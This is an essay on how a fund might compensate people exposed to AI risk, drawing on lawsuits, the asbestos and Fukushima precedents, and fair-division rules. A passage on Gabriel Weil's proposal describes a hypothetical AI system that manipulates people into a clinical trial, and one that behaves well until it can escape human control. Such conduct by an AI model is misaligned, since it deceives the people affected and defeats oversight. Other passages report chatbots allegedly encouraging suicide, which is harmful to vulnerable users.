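People who live under dictators have no say over AI or much else, and AI companies aren't to blame for that. A Norwegian can vote out the Norwegian government but not the American Congress or OpenAI's board. If the complaint is that AI companies don't answer to people abroad, the Norwegian has the same complaint as somebody in a dictatorship. Charging the companies more for people in dictatorships would make them pay for what the dictator did. It would also bring more money into a country that abolished its elections. In China, the same government regulates the companies and denies people a free vote, so it is a better target for this complaint than a company in California.

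### A larger share, a supplement or a seat

If a fund did want to pay people for lacking a voice, it could multiply their claims or add a flat sum. The choice depends partly on how much say they should have had. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) argues that a person's vote on a decision should count in proportion to how much the decision affects them. In one example, three people vote on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to a different person and slightly bothers the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals fail. With weighted votes, all three pass, and everyone gets what they care about most.

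Suppose people should have a say in proportion to what they stand to lose. If a girl would lose seventy years of life to extinction and a subscriber would lose twelve, she should have nearly six times the subscriber's say. Keeping her from voting therefore takes more from her than it would from the subscriber, which supports multiplying her claim. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca think everyone should have the same total voting power, to divide among the decisions that affect them, which fits a flat sum better. The argument about domination also fits a flat sum better, because a company that ignores a girl and her grandmother has unchecked power over both.

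Neither method gives the girl much more when the fund is fixed, because so many other people have no say either. Suppose we divide $75 billion among 8.3 billion people and treat only Americans as having a say.

| Arrangement | Each person abroad | Each American |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $9.04 | $9.04 |
| Shares 50% larger for people abroad | $9.16 | $6.11 |
| $1 extra for people abroad, then equal shares | $9.08 | $8.08 |

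The larger share gives the girl another 12 cents and costs the subscriber almost $3. Companies could instead pay a supplement on top of the fund. Paying $10 a year for each person abroad would cost them about $80 billion a year.

A supplement could also become a fee for ignoring people. Suppose a factory pays its neighbours an extra $50 a year because it doesn't consult them. If it then decides to store twice as much poison, it owes them more for the added risk but nothing more for failing to consult them. The factory will keep paying the $50 if that costs less than consulting them and listening to their answer.

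Giving people a say in the decision would address the complaint directly. Bostrom and colleagues give another reason to spread power widely, which is that most people would rather have certain control over their own life than a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives. The say need not be a vote. Fung and Gray mention the right to speak at a public meeting, union representation, and laws that oblige decision-makers to review how their choices affect people. A law could require American regulators to count expected deaths abroad when they approve a new system, which would help the girl in Azerbaijan even if nobody from her country attended a hearing.

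A more ambitious plan would draw 1,000 people at random from the whole world and let them delay a dangerous project. About 41 would be American, and one or two would come from Azerbaijan. The group would need time and information, since many members would know little about AI. *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Global Issues, 2026) reports the UN secretary-general's figure that a third of humanity is still offline. The girl would be too young to take part. Somebody could speak for her, but Lagerspetz argues that representation counts as participation only if you can authorise your representative.

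A seat can't compensate people for risks they have already borne. If the danger has passed by 2060, money is the only remedy left for the girl. Before then, a fund could pay people a small flat sum for each year in which they had no real say, and stop once they got one. Someone other than the companies would have to judge whether the say was real, because the companies would save money by offering one just for show.

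### Counting silence twice

A fund that pays people more because they are vulnerable may already compensate them for part of their lack of a say. Suppose someone in a poor country has a 0.18% risk of dying in a disaster that leaves survivors. If the country had a say in who gets vaccines first, the risk would be 0.12%. At $25,000 for each percentage point of risk, the person's claim is $4,500, of which $1,500 is due to the country's lack of a say.

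If the fund then multiplies the claim by 1.5 because the person has no say, it adds $2,250 and pays $6,750. It has paid once for the deaths that a seat would have prevented and again for the lack of a seat. This double counting gets worse if the fund also uses a vulnerability score that rates countries as more vulnerable if their governments are weak.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose giving people's votes more weight the worse off they are. Angell and Huseby reject this because they think a vote's weight should depend only on how much the decision affects the voter. A compensation fund that copied the proposal would pay people extra for being poor but label the payment as compensation for having no say, even if it had already increased their claims because their hospitals are bad.

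To avoid this, the fund could imagine that the person had a seat but faced the same danger, and ask which complaint would disappear. The 0.18% risk would remain, so only the complaint about unchecked power would disappear. A Norwegian has that complaint too, so if the fund pays anything for it, both should get the same amount.

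## People already harmed by AI and people only at risk

A supplement for having no say in the risk, like compensation for exposure to it, would go to people who have not yet been hurt. Other people have already lost a child, their liberty or their income because of AI. If a fund is too small to compensate everyone, paying people who are only at risk leaves less money for those already harmed.

### Present victims

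Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father believes that ChatGPT persuaded Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026)). The father's suit is one of 33 against OpenAI that a San Francisco judge is handling together (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, but if the court decides it is a product, the families can use product liability law, which is stricter. Google faces a suit alleging that its chatbot, Gemini, helped a 13-year-old girl plan to kill herself (Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026)).

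Even a family with a good case may collect little. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died, and the suit ended in a settlement. The company declared bankruptcy in October 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). It owes more than $50 million, and Disney has made an opening bid of $20 million (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). If it sold for that price and all its creditors ranked equally, they would get less than 40 cents on the dollar.

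Victims of sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, often can't find out who made them. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 American law, requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't let victims sue for damages.

Governments have also harmed people by relying on software. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams and held him for about 30 hours because a facial-recognition system had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The city paid him $300,000 in 2024. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to choose which childcare-benefit claims to check, and wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Some fell deep into debt repaying money they had been entitled to. The government later offered victims at least €30,000 each.

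### How authors got their money

The largest payout so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay for downloading books from illegal online libraries. A judge approved the settlement in July 2026, at about $3,000 a book, according to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The judge allowed about $101.6 million of the $187.5 million the lawyers had requested in fees, which left roughly $195 more for each claimed book.

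Every title gets the same amount, regardless of sales. For most books, the publisher and author split the money equally unless one of them asks for a different division. The lawyers proposed this default because they couldn't review every contract (Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025)). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls publishers the big winners.

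The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* says that owners claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works, or 91.3%, compared with about 10% in a typical class action. The first instalment, due in late November, was $2,203.56 a book, about 70% of the total. Anthropic had to pay the rest into the settlement fund within 30 days of going public. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, if claimants disagree about a book, the administrators set it aside and pay everyone else first.

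Some authors got nothing because nobody had registered their books with the US Copyright Office in time. They keep whatever right to sue they had. The authors who were paid gave up only their claims over Anthropic's past copying, so they can still sue over future conduct or its models' outputs.

A fund for AI risk could copy much of this, especially the narrow release. If the girl accepts $9 for being in danger, she should still be able to sue a company whose system later blinds her.

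The order of payment is harder to defend. At present, the people paid first are those whose claims are easiest to prove, and they usually aren't the ones who lost the most. Novelists are getting cheques while Habib's father waits for a court to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The main reason is that American copyright law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, so authors who registered in time don't have to prove that piracy reduced their sales, whereas a bereaved parent has to prove what caused the death.

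### Reasons to pay present victims first

When AI has already harmed someone, the harm is certain. Williams could be paid without anyone deciding whether the risk of AI catastrophe is LeCun's 0% or Yudkowsky's near-100%. The cause can still be uncertain, as in the case of Mathias Habib, where everyone agrees that he is dead and the dispute is about how far ChatGPT contributed. The girl is only at risk, so we know who is building AI but not whether it will hurt her.

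People already harmed by AI often need money urgently. A parent who has lost a child may need therapy and time off work this year, and a family that the tax authority has pushed into debt could lose its home. An extra $9 will rarely matter as much to someone who is only at risk. But many authors can wait for their $1,500, so urgency is a reason to put some present victims first, but not all of them.

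We can also identify many of the people AI has already harmed. Administrators of the Anthropic settlement sent notices to nearly 595,000 possible claimants. But a woman whose classmate has used AI to make a sexual image of her may never learn that it exists.

Paying present victims first would also be cheap, at least for now. Suppose their claims come to $10 billion, enough to cover 4,000 deaths at $2.5 million each, and the fund has the $75 billion from selling 5% of Anthropic. If it pays them in full and divides the remaining $65 billion among everyone in the world, each person gets $7.83 instead of $9.04. The girl loses about $1.20, and it would be hard to justify to a bereaved family paying her that amount before their claim.

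### Reasons not to

A 1% chance of extinction means 83 million expected deaths, which is vastly more than AI has caused so far. If claims should follow the size of the expected loss, people at risk are owed far more in total than present victims are. No court can pay them after an extinction, either. (The dead can't collect in the present cases, but their parents can.)

Present victims also have claims against different parties, though calling them all "AI victims" makes their claims look more alike than they are. Detroit police arrested Williams, and the Dutch state wronged the parents. If the fund's money comes from Anthropic's shares, it isn't clear why any of it should go to a family in Rotterdam.

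Another objection is that we favour known people over statistical ones, meaning people who will be hurt but whom we can't yet name. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public will send money for a named six-year-old who needs an operation, but will hardly notice a budget cut that causes a few more hospital deaths. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment in 2007 in which people could give some of their $5 to a charity. Those who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about millions of hungry people.

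This is a serious objection to taking money away from prevention. If spending $10 billion on safety lowered the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point, it would save 83,000 lives on average, while giving the money to 4,000 bereaved families would save none. But a fund that only pays compensation saves no lives, whoever it pays. The girl is in just as much danger after she gets her $9, so favoring a bereaved family over her doesn't sacrifice anyone's life out of sympathy for the family.

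Extinction would kill everyone, so we know who the possible victims are, but not whether it will happen. They therefore aren't statistical victims in the usual sense of people who can't be identified in advance. The victims of an AI-designed virus would be statistical, since it would kill some people and spare others.

### AlgorithmWatch's case for the present

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that governments should concentrate on harms from the systems companies are already building. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by endless future generations, which makes that risk outweigh any present injustice. They add that probabilities about superintelligence are opinions rather than observed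 frequencies.

They also think the focus on extinction suits AI companies. The companies keep profiting as long as AI stays under control, and losing control would leave nobody to care about profits. Meanwhile, they can look responsible by funding safety research. Neglecting present harms could also be dangerous, because violations of people's rights might weaken democracy and leave it unable to cooperate against a larger threat.

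People who worry about catastrophe have some good replies. Their argument doesn't depend on counting endless future generations, since a 0.1% risk of death for everyone now alive means 8.3 million expected deaths. Refusing to choose a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because paying the girl nothing has the same effect as choosing zero. If companies had to compensate everyone they endangered, taking extinction seriously would cost them a lot of money now. AlgorithmWatch prefers rights to calculations, but McCarthy's argument for paying the girl is also based on a right.

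AlgorithmWatch has a stronger argument about what happens when expected value alone decides who gets paid. Suppose a 1% risk gives everyone a $25,000 claim, and the $75 billion fund pays every claim at the same rate. Each claimant would get about 36 cents for every $1,000 owed, so parents with a $2.5 million claim for a dead child would get about $900. At Hubinger's 10%, they would get about $90, even if the fund only multiplied everyone's $25,000 claim by ten. A higher estimate of future risk would therefore reduce payments to people already harmed.

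### When injured and exposed people share a lawyer

Asbestos can take decades to make someone ill, so American courts have had to deal with people who were already sick alongside far more people who might become sick. In 1993 a group of companies tried to settle with both at once. The settlement covered the hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of people who had been exposed to the companies' asbestos through their own or a relative's work and hadn't yet sued. Those who developed certain diseases would get sums within fixed ranges, which wouldn't rise with inflation, and the companies would pay only a limited number of claims each year. Exposed people who weren't ill would get nothing, even in states whose law allowed them to claim for fear of illness or for medical check-ups.

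The Supreme Court rejected this arrangement in *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997). The same few people had represented the whole class, although some class members were ill and others weren't. The ill wanted "generous immediate payments", the court said, while the others needed "an ample, inflation-protected fund for the future". The court also doubted that people who felt well, or didn't know about their exposure, could sensibly decide whether to leave the class.

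The same conflict could arise over AI. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge has appointed four lead lawyers for the people suing OpenAI and Microsoft. If OpenAI offered those lawyers a settlement that also covered anyone ChatGPT might hurt in future, a California court would probably have the same worry as the court in *Amchem*. The lawyers' clients want money now and would have little reason to reject an offer for the sake of people who haven't been hurt.

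The interests of present victims can also conflict. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports separate suits on behalf of his estate and hers. Her estate could argue that both OpenAI and her son were responsible for her death, which his estate might well deny.

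Extinction changes the conflict that the court described. People exposed to asbestos wanted the fund to last because they might need it in thirty years. Money saved until an extinction would help no one, so the girl wants to be paid for that risk immediately, and she competes with the injured for the same year's money. For the risk of an AI-designed virus, she is more like the asbestos worker who feels well, and would want the fund to hold some money in reserve in case she became a victim.

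### The letter in the drawer

The credit-reporting company TransUnion used to warn businesses when a customer's name resembled one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It compared only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer saw such a warning and refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar warnings in their files, and a jury awarded each of them more than $7,300.

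In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of the 8,185 people with false warnings in their TransUnion files couldn't recover damages for them. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of these people to businesses during a seven-month period, and the court found that they had suffered a real harm. Nobody outside the company had seen the warnings about the other 6,332. The court compared their situation to someone writing an insulting letter and leaving it in a drawer. The risk that TransUnion would send the reports later might justify an order to stop it, but not damages.

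The company had been equally careless about all of them. Which group someone fell into was largely luck, since it depended on whether a business asked for their report in those months.

The girl's position is like that of the 6,332. A federal court might order a company to stop endangering her if she could show that the danger was serious and imminent enough, but it probably wouldn't award her money for having been in danger. Negligence law would be a further obstacle because it requires actual damage. However, *TransUnion* concerns who can sue in federal court, and it doesn't stop Congress from creating a fund that pays people for exposure without a lawsuit.

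### Who owns the damages from a near miss

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to charge companies for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, since courts might not survive one. Developers of advanced AI would pay for harm their systems cause even if they had been careful, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers already must. If the harm seemed like it could easily have been a catastrophe, the company would also pay punitive damages, an amount beyond the victim's loss, based on the risk of that catastrophe.

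In Weil's example, a drug company tells an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Nobody wanted it to deceive anyone. A more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control.

In an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes how a court might calculate the damages. Suppose that using the system had one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths, and one in a million of causing extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to 8,300. At $2.5 million each, 8,400 deaths come to $21 billion. If only one in ten such risks led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $210 billion for companies to pay the full cost on average.

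Now suppose ten injured volunteers each lost $1 million, and the punitive damages are $21 billion. If the volunteers keep it all, they get $2.1 billion each. But the whole world was at risk, and if everyone shares the money, each person gets about $2.50. At $2.5 million a life, that is almost exactly what each person was owed for a one-in-a-million chance of death.

Weil says that the people harmed would bring the suit. He wants the damages to deter companies, and paying $21 billion deters a company equally whoever receives the money. But if the damages are meant as compensation, most of the money seems to belong to everyone. The volunteers have a full claim for their injuries, but their claim for the risk of extinction is the same as the girl's.

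American law offers some support for sharing. In a 2007 case about a smoker's death, the Supreme Court held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people who aren't part of the lawsuit. The ruling is an obstacle to Weil's plan, but it also suggests that one plaintiff shouldn't collect on behalf of strangers. Indiana sends three-quarters of punitive damages to a state fund for victims of violent crime. The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey has argued that part of such awards should go to other people the defendant harmed.

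The volunteers would still need a reason to sue, because if they didn't, there would be no award to share. If together they kept 1% of it, each would get $21 million on top of the $1 million for the injury, and everyone else would still get about $2.50. But the company could offer each of them $50 million to settle before the verdict. The volunteers would get more, the company would save more than $20 billion, and the girl would get nothing. To prevent this, a law could require a judge to approve any settlement of a near miss, after hearing from a lawyer representing everyone who had been at risk.

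The plan would also be hard to carry out in American courts, which award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages, and in the example they are 2,100 times as large.

It also needs plenty of near misses. Weil explains that if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest loss a company could insure. Insurance policies currently cover up to around $10 billion, so the limit would be $10 trillion. At $2.5 million a life, the damages for extinction would be about 2,000 times that limit. With only ten near misses for each catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion.

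Few present victims could use the plan, because Weil would base the damages partly on whether preventing their harm would also make a catastrophe less likely. The families suing OpenAI might argue that a chatbot that keeps a suicidal teenager talking is pursuing a goal its makers should never have given it, and that a more capable system with the same flaw could be far more dangerous. Williams would find it much harder to make that argument about a bad match in a police database, and authors could hardly make it about pirated novels.

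### Strict priority, separate funds and a reserve

A fund could divide its money between the two groups in at least three ways. It could give strict priority to people already harmed, paying them in full before dividing what is left among people at risk. It could split into separate funds, with the amount for each group fixed in advance. Or it could pay present victims and hold the rest in reserve for people who are harmed later.

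Suppose the fund has $75 billion and present victims are owed $10 billion. In 2030, an AI disaster injures more people, who are owed $100 billion. The table excludes interest.

| Rule | Present victims | Everyone at risk, in 2026 | Victims in 2030 | If there is no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Paid in full | $7.83 each | Nothing | Nothing is left over |
| Separate funds: $25 billion for harm, $50 billion for risk | Paid in full | $6.02 each | 15 cents on the dollar | $15 billion is left over |
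| Reserve | Paid in full | Nothing | 65 cents on the dollar | $65 billion is left over |

Under strict priority, people who get hurt later lose out because the fund has already given their money to people who were unhurt in 2026. Even a fund that pays only the injured can run out of money. Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos company, set up a trust for its victims that opened in 1988. The trust paid claims in full at first, but within about two years it was nearly out of cash. From 1995 it paid 10% of each claim's value, and later 5%, so two people with the same cancer could get very different sums depending on when they fell ill.

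Strict priority for people already harmed can also put trivial harms ahead of serious risks. Someone who lost $100 because of a chatbot's mistake would come before a girl with a 10% chance of death. It would also give people who are only at risk a reason to describe their worry as an injury.

Separate funds keep each group's claims from using up the other's money, but someone has to guess the right split. In the example, victims in 2030 would get 15 cents for each dollar they are owed, even though the fund had sent $6.02 to every healthy billionaire four years earlier. If nobody is harmed, $15 billion sits unused while people at risk have received only a tiny part of what they are owed.

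A reserve helps later victims most. Similarly, American law now requires asbestos trusts like Manville's to treat present and future claims in much the same way, and a court appoints someone to represent people who aren't ill yet. But a reserve gives the girl nothing for the risk of extinction. If AI kills her and everyone else in 2035, the $65 billion will have helped no one. If nothing happens, she might get her $7.83 in 2060, but the subscriber would probably have died before being paid.

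A mixture would avoid the worst of these failures. The fund could pay for deaths and serious injuries first, up to a limit for each person, much as the Gulf War commission paid individuals their first $2,500 before companies got anything. It could then pay people now for the risk of extinction and keep a reserve for disasters that leave survivors.

It would help if present victims sought compensation elsewhere before turning to the fund. They usually have a particular company or government to sue, whereas the girl's claim for exposure is much harder to bring against anyone. If OpenAI is liable for a death, OpenAI should pay. The fund could step in when a company has gone bankrupt. If a bereaved family recovered only 40 cents on the dollar from a bankrupt Character.AI, for example, the fund could pay the other 60.

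## Dividing a fund too small for all claims

After paying or setting aside money for people already harmed, a fund has to divide the rest among people who are only at risk. The simplest way is to give each of them the same amount.

### Equal or weighted shares

The argument for equal shares is strongest if extinction is the main danger. The girl's death would be no less bad than the subscriber's, extinction would kill them both, and living in a poorer country would add little to her total risk.

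Equal shares are also cheap to administer, because nobody has to score the subscriber's consent or the girl's lack of a vote, or settle disputes over those scores.

Bostrom and colleagues give another reason to spread the money widely. Nobody yet knows who will gain most from superintelligence, and an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who is already rich. Most people would therefore do well to agree in advance to share some of the gains, much as they buy insurance. This supports including everyone, but it doesn't show that the shares should be exactly equal.

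The main argument for weighted shares is that people stand to lose different amounts. If the girl would lose seventy years of life and the subscriber twelve, equal payments give the subscriber almost six times as much for each lost year. If designed viruses are a bigger danger than extinction, someone in a poor country may be two or three times as likely to die as someone in a rich one. Lack of a voice is a weaker reason for unequal shares, because nearly everyone lacks one.

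### What people near Fukushima received

Japan has tried a weighted scheme for people exposed to a danger. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the government ordered people near the plant to leave. Many people outside the evacuation zones also feared radiation. That December, a government committee decided that 1.5 million people in 23 municipalities should be compensated, according to Fukushima Medical University's *FUKUSHIMA Lives on the Line*. Children and pregnant women would get ¥400,000 each (then about $5,100), and everyone else ¥80,000.

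The committee's guideline, *中間指針追補（自主的避難等に係る損害について）* (2011), explains the difference. In the first weeks, when people had little information, anyone could reasonably be afraid. Fear remained reasonable for children and pregnant women after that, because people generally recognised that they might be more sensitive to radiation. The ¥400,000 therefore covered the period up to the end of December and the ¥80,000 only the early part of the crisis, so the committee wasn't claiming that radiation was five times as dangerous to a child.

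These payments were for fear, disruption and extra living costs, not for the chance of getting cancer. The committee paid by age, pregnancy and place of residence. It didn't ask anyone to prove that they had been frightened, even though a baby too young to be afraid might seem to have a weak claim. A fund for AI risk would do something similar if it paid people for exposure.

Under the guideline, people who left the area got the same amount as people who stayed. The committee reasoned that leaving cost money but relieved the fear of living there, and that some people had no real choice about staying. It also thought that checking who had left, and for how long, would be extremely difficult and would delay the payments.

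The plant's owner, TEPCO, didn't follow this entirely. It added ¥200,000 for children and pregnant women who had left, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco to pay ¥600,000 to pregnant voluntary evacuees* (2012). Many who left had wanted to be reimbursed for their actual costs, but TEPCO said those applications would take too much work and delay payment.

New guidelines later raised the sum for other adults from ¥80,000 to ¥200,000, according to Asia News Network's *Scope of Fukushima nuclear accident compensation expanded*. TEPCO's *中間指針第五次追補等を踏まえた賠償基準の全体概要* (2023) shows that this sum covers the whole period to the end of December 2011 and that children's payments didn't rise. A child's basic payment had been five times an adult's but covered a longer period, and it is now twice an adult's for the same period. A fund for AI risk should keep enough money in reserve to pay for similar revisions.

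TEPCO also pays some children born after the accident. If their parents had to leave certain zones, the children can get ¥30,000 for each month they spent in evacuation, in some cases up to March 2017. The payment is for the upbringing they missed because their parents had lost their old way of life. Eligibility doesn't depend on whether the same children would have been born without the accident.

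### Writing a claim as a formula

The considerations from the earlier steps can go into one formula:

Claim = *p* × *L* × (1 − *c*) − *b* + *v*

Here *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* is the loss in money, and *c* is the discount for consent, which runs from 0 to 1. The monetary value of any benefits that the fund may fairly subtract is *b*, and *v* is a sum of money added for having no voice. If the result is negative, the claim is zero. If someone faces several separate dangers, the fund adds up *p* × *L* for each. Vulnerability has no separate term because bad hospitals already raise *p* and a lack of savings raises *L*.

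Suppose the girl, the subscriber and the engineer each have an expected loss of 80, in whatever units the fund uses.

| Claimant | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | Discount for consent (*c*) | Benefits (*b*) | Voice (*v*) | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl | 80 | 0% | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Subscriber | 80 | 0% | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Engineer | 80 | 25% | 20 | 0 | 40 |

These adjustments are much larger than the earlier arguments support, but they are convenient for showing how the formula works. An engineer can't escape extinction by resigning, so consent should barely reduce the engineer's claim. Without any adjustments, all three would claim 80.

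A fund could instead express every adjustment as a percentage and apply the percentages in turn. The girl's supplement of 20 and the deduction for benefits each become 25% of 80. The girl still claims 100 and the subscriber 60, but the engineer now claims 80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 45, because the second deduction takes 25% of 60, which is only 15.

That difference is small, but it grows if the risk changes. If the panel decides the danger is ten times greater, each expected loss becomes 800.

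| Claimant | Fixed sums for benefits and voice | Percentages for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Girl | 820 | 1,000 |
| Subscriber | 780 | 600 |
| Engineer | 580 | 450 |

With fixed sums, the girl's claim is now only 5% larger than the subscriber's, but with percentages it is still 67% larger. So two people who agree on every adjustment at today's estimate of the risk could disagree badly when that estimate changes.

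The fund should multiply some factors and add or subtract others. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening and would kill 9% of the people in a country, those numbers have to be multiplied. Consent also works as a percentage, since it covers some fraction of the risk. But a free tablet is worth the same to the girl whether her risk of death is 1% or 10%, so the fund should subtract its value as a fixed sum. Her complaint that nobody asked her is also much the same at either risk, so any payment for it should be a fixed sum too.

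TEPCO adds supplements together when it pays evacuees. Someone who had to leave home might get ¥100,000 a month, plus ¥30,000 for having a disability and ¥30,000 for being pregnant, for a total of ¥160,000. Compounding two 30% increases would have made it ¥169,000. To limit double counting, TEPCO gives a person who is disabled, seriously ill and in need of care only one of those three supplements. If the monthly supplements come to more than ¥100,000, the company reviews the case individually.

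### Broome on fairness

The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. He defines a claim as a reason to give someone a good, when that reason is also a duty owed to that person. Heilmann and Wintein (2015), in *How to be fairer*, quote his conditions: equal claims require equal satisfaction, stronger claims require more than weaker ones, and a stronger claim may not simply override a weaker one. If Broome is right, the fund can't give all its money to the girl just because her claim is the strongest.

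*How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann 2024) gives the example of Romeo, who owes Abram $20 and Benvolio $60 but has only $40. The natural division is $10 and $30, which pays each of them half of what he is owed. But Broome thinks fairness is only about how people fare compared with one another, so $5 and $15 would be just as fair. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that people with equal claims could get "none at all" and fairness would still be perfect.

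On Broome's view, an AI company that pays nobody is fair, since it treats everyone alike. He still thinks claims ought to be satisfied, but he doesn't consider this duty part of fairness. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that fairness itself requires satisfying claims as far as possible, and Wintein and Heilmann agree, but companies have to pay on either view.

Wintein and Heilmann also distinguish the amount of a claim from its strength. The amount is what it would take to pay someone in full, and the strength is how much reason there is to pay that person compared with others. Suppose all three of our claimants are owed 80, but the girl's claim is twice as strong because she needs the money more. Their proposed rule weights each amount by its strength but never gives anyone more than they are owed:

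- If the fund has 80, the girl gets 40 and the others 20 each.
- If it has 200, the weights would give her 100, so it pays her 80 and the others 60 each.
- If it has 240, everyone gets 80.

If the fund had instead doubled the amount of the girl's claim to 160, it would pay everyone three-quarters of their claim in the last case. She would get 120, which is more than the companies owe her, and the others would get only 60 each. Being poor doesn't make the companies' debt to her larger, so a fund should count urgent need towards the strength of a claim. It should count extra years of life lost towards the amount. *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* criticises an earlier theory, by the philosopher Benjamin Curtis, for counting only amounts.

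### Dividing 80 among claims of 200

Suppose a fund has 100. It reserves 10 for people already injured and 10 for later generations, which leaves 80. The girl claims 100, the subscriber 60 and the engineer 40, as in the first table. All three claims are equally strong, but they total 200.

Economists call dividing a fund too small for all claims a bankruptcy problem, because a judge faces the same task when a company can't pay its creditors in full. The modern mathematics goes back to papers by Barry O'Neill in 1982 and by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler in 1985. Heilmann and Wintein describe several of the proposed rules for dividing the money.

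The proportional rule pays everyone the same fraction of their claim. The fund has 80 and the claims total 200, so it pays 40% of each claim. The girl gets 40, the subscriber 24 and the engineer 16.

Under the equal-awards rule, everyone gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claim. A third of 80 is about 26.7, which is less than even the engineer's claim, so each gets that amount. If the engineer had claimed only 20, the engineer would have got 20 and the other two 30 each.

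Under the equal-losses rule, everyone falls short by the same amount, except that nobody can lose more than they claim. The total shortfall is 200 − 80 = 120, or 40 each. The girl gets 60, the subscriber 20 and the engineer nothing.

The Talmud, the ancient collection of Jewish law and commentary, describes a stranger way to divide an estate. A man dies owing three creditors 100, 200 and 300. If he leaves 100, they get equal shares. If he leaves 300, they get 50, 100 and 150, which is proportional. But if he leaves 200, they get 50, 75 and 75. According to *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*, scholars had written for some 1,500 years about what rule produced these shares before Aumann and Maschler identified it.

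Their answer is to cut every claim in half. If the estate is less than half the total claims, the equal-awards rule divides it, with nobody getting more than half their claim. If the estate is larger, everyone gets half their claim, and the equal-losses rule divides the remaining money among the other halves. In our example the half-claims are 50, 30 and 20, which come to 100, so the 80 isn't enough to pay them all. An equal split would give each person 26.7, but the engineer's limit is 20, so the engineer gets 20 and the girl and the subscriber get 30 each.

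The reason for using halves is easiest to see with two people. The subscriber and the engineer have 50 between them. The engineer claims only 40, so the other 10 goes to the subscriber without dispute. They both want the remaining 40 and split it equally, which gives the subscriber 30 in total and the engineer 20. The same reasoning works for every pair. York College's *The Talmudic Algorithm* calls this property consistency. If we pool what some of the claimants received and divide it again among them by the same rule, nobody's share changes.

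Under O'Neill's rule, each claimant gets the average of what they would receive if the claimants arrived in a random order and each took as much of their claim as the remaining money covered. If the girl arrives first, she takes all 80. If the engineer arrives first and the girl second, they get 40 each. Averaged over all six possible orders, the girl gets 36.7, the subscriber 26.7 and the engineer 16.7.

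| Rule | Girl (claims 100) | Subscriber (claims 60) | Engineer (claims 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Equal awards | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Equal losses | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Talmud | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| O'Neill | 36.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

The equal-losses rule violates Broome's condition that weaker claims get something. The equal-awards rule and the Talmud rule give the girl no more than the subscriber, although she claims much more. If the three claims are equally strong and differ only in amount, Broome's view requires paying the same percentage of each, and only the proportional rule does that here.

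Curtis argued that this rule follows from the simple idea of treating claims equally. Heilmann and Wintein reply that the other rules also treat claims equally, in their own ways. Equal awards equalises what people get, for example, and equal losses equalises what they go without. They cite a proof that only the proportional rule meets all of these conditions:

- It spends the whole fund.
- It pays people with equal claims the same.
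- It gives the same answer whether we divide the money or the shortfall.
- It gives the same answer whether the fund pays all at once or in instalments.

Heilmann and Wintein doubt that the condition about instalments has much to do with fairness. It would still matter a great deal for a fund that paid every year, because without it the claimants would have a reason to fight over the timetable. Suppose our fund pays 40 now and 40 next year, each time applying the Talmud rule to what it still owes. Each payment gives everyone 13.3, so the engineer ends up with 26.7 instead of the 20 she would get from a single payment of 80.

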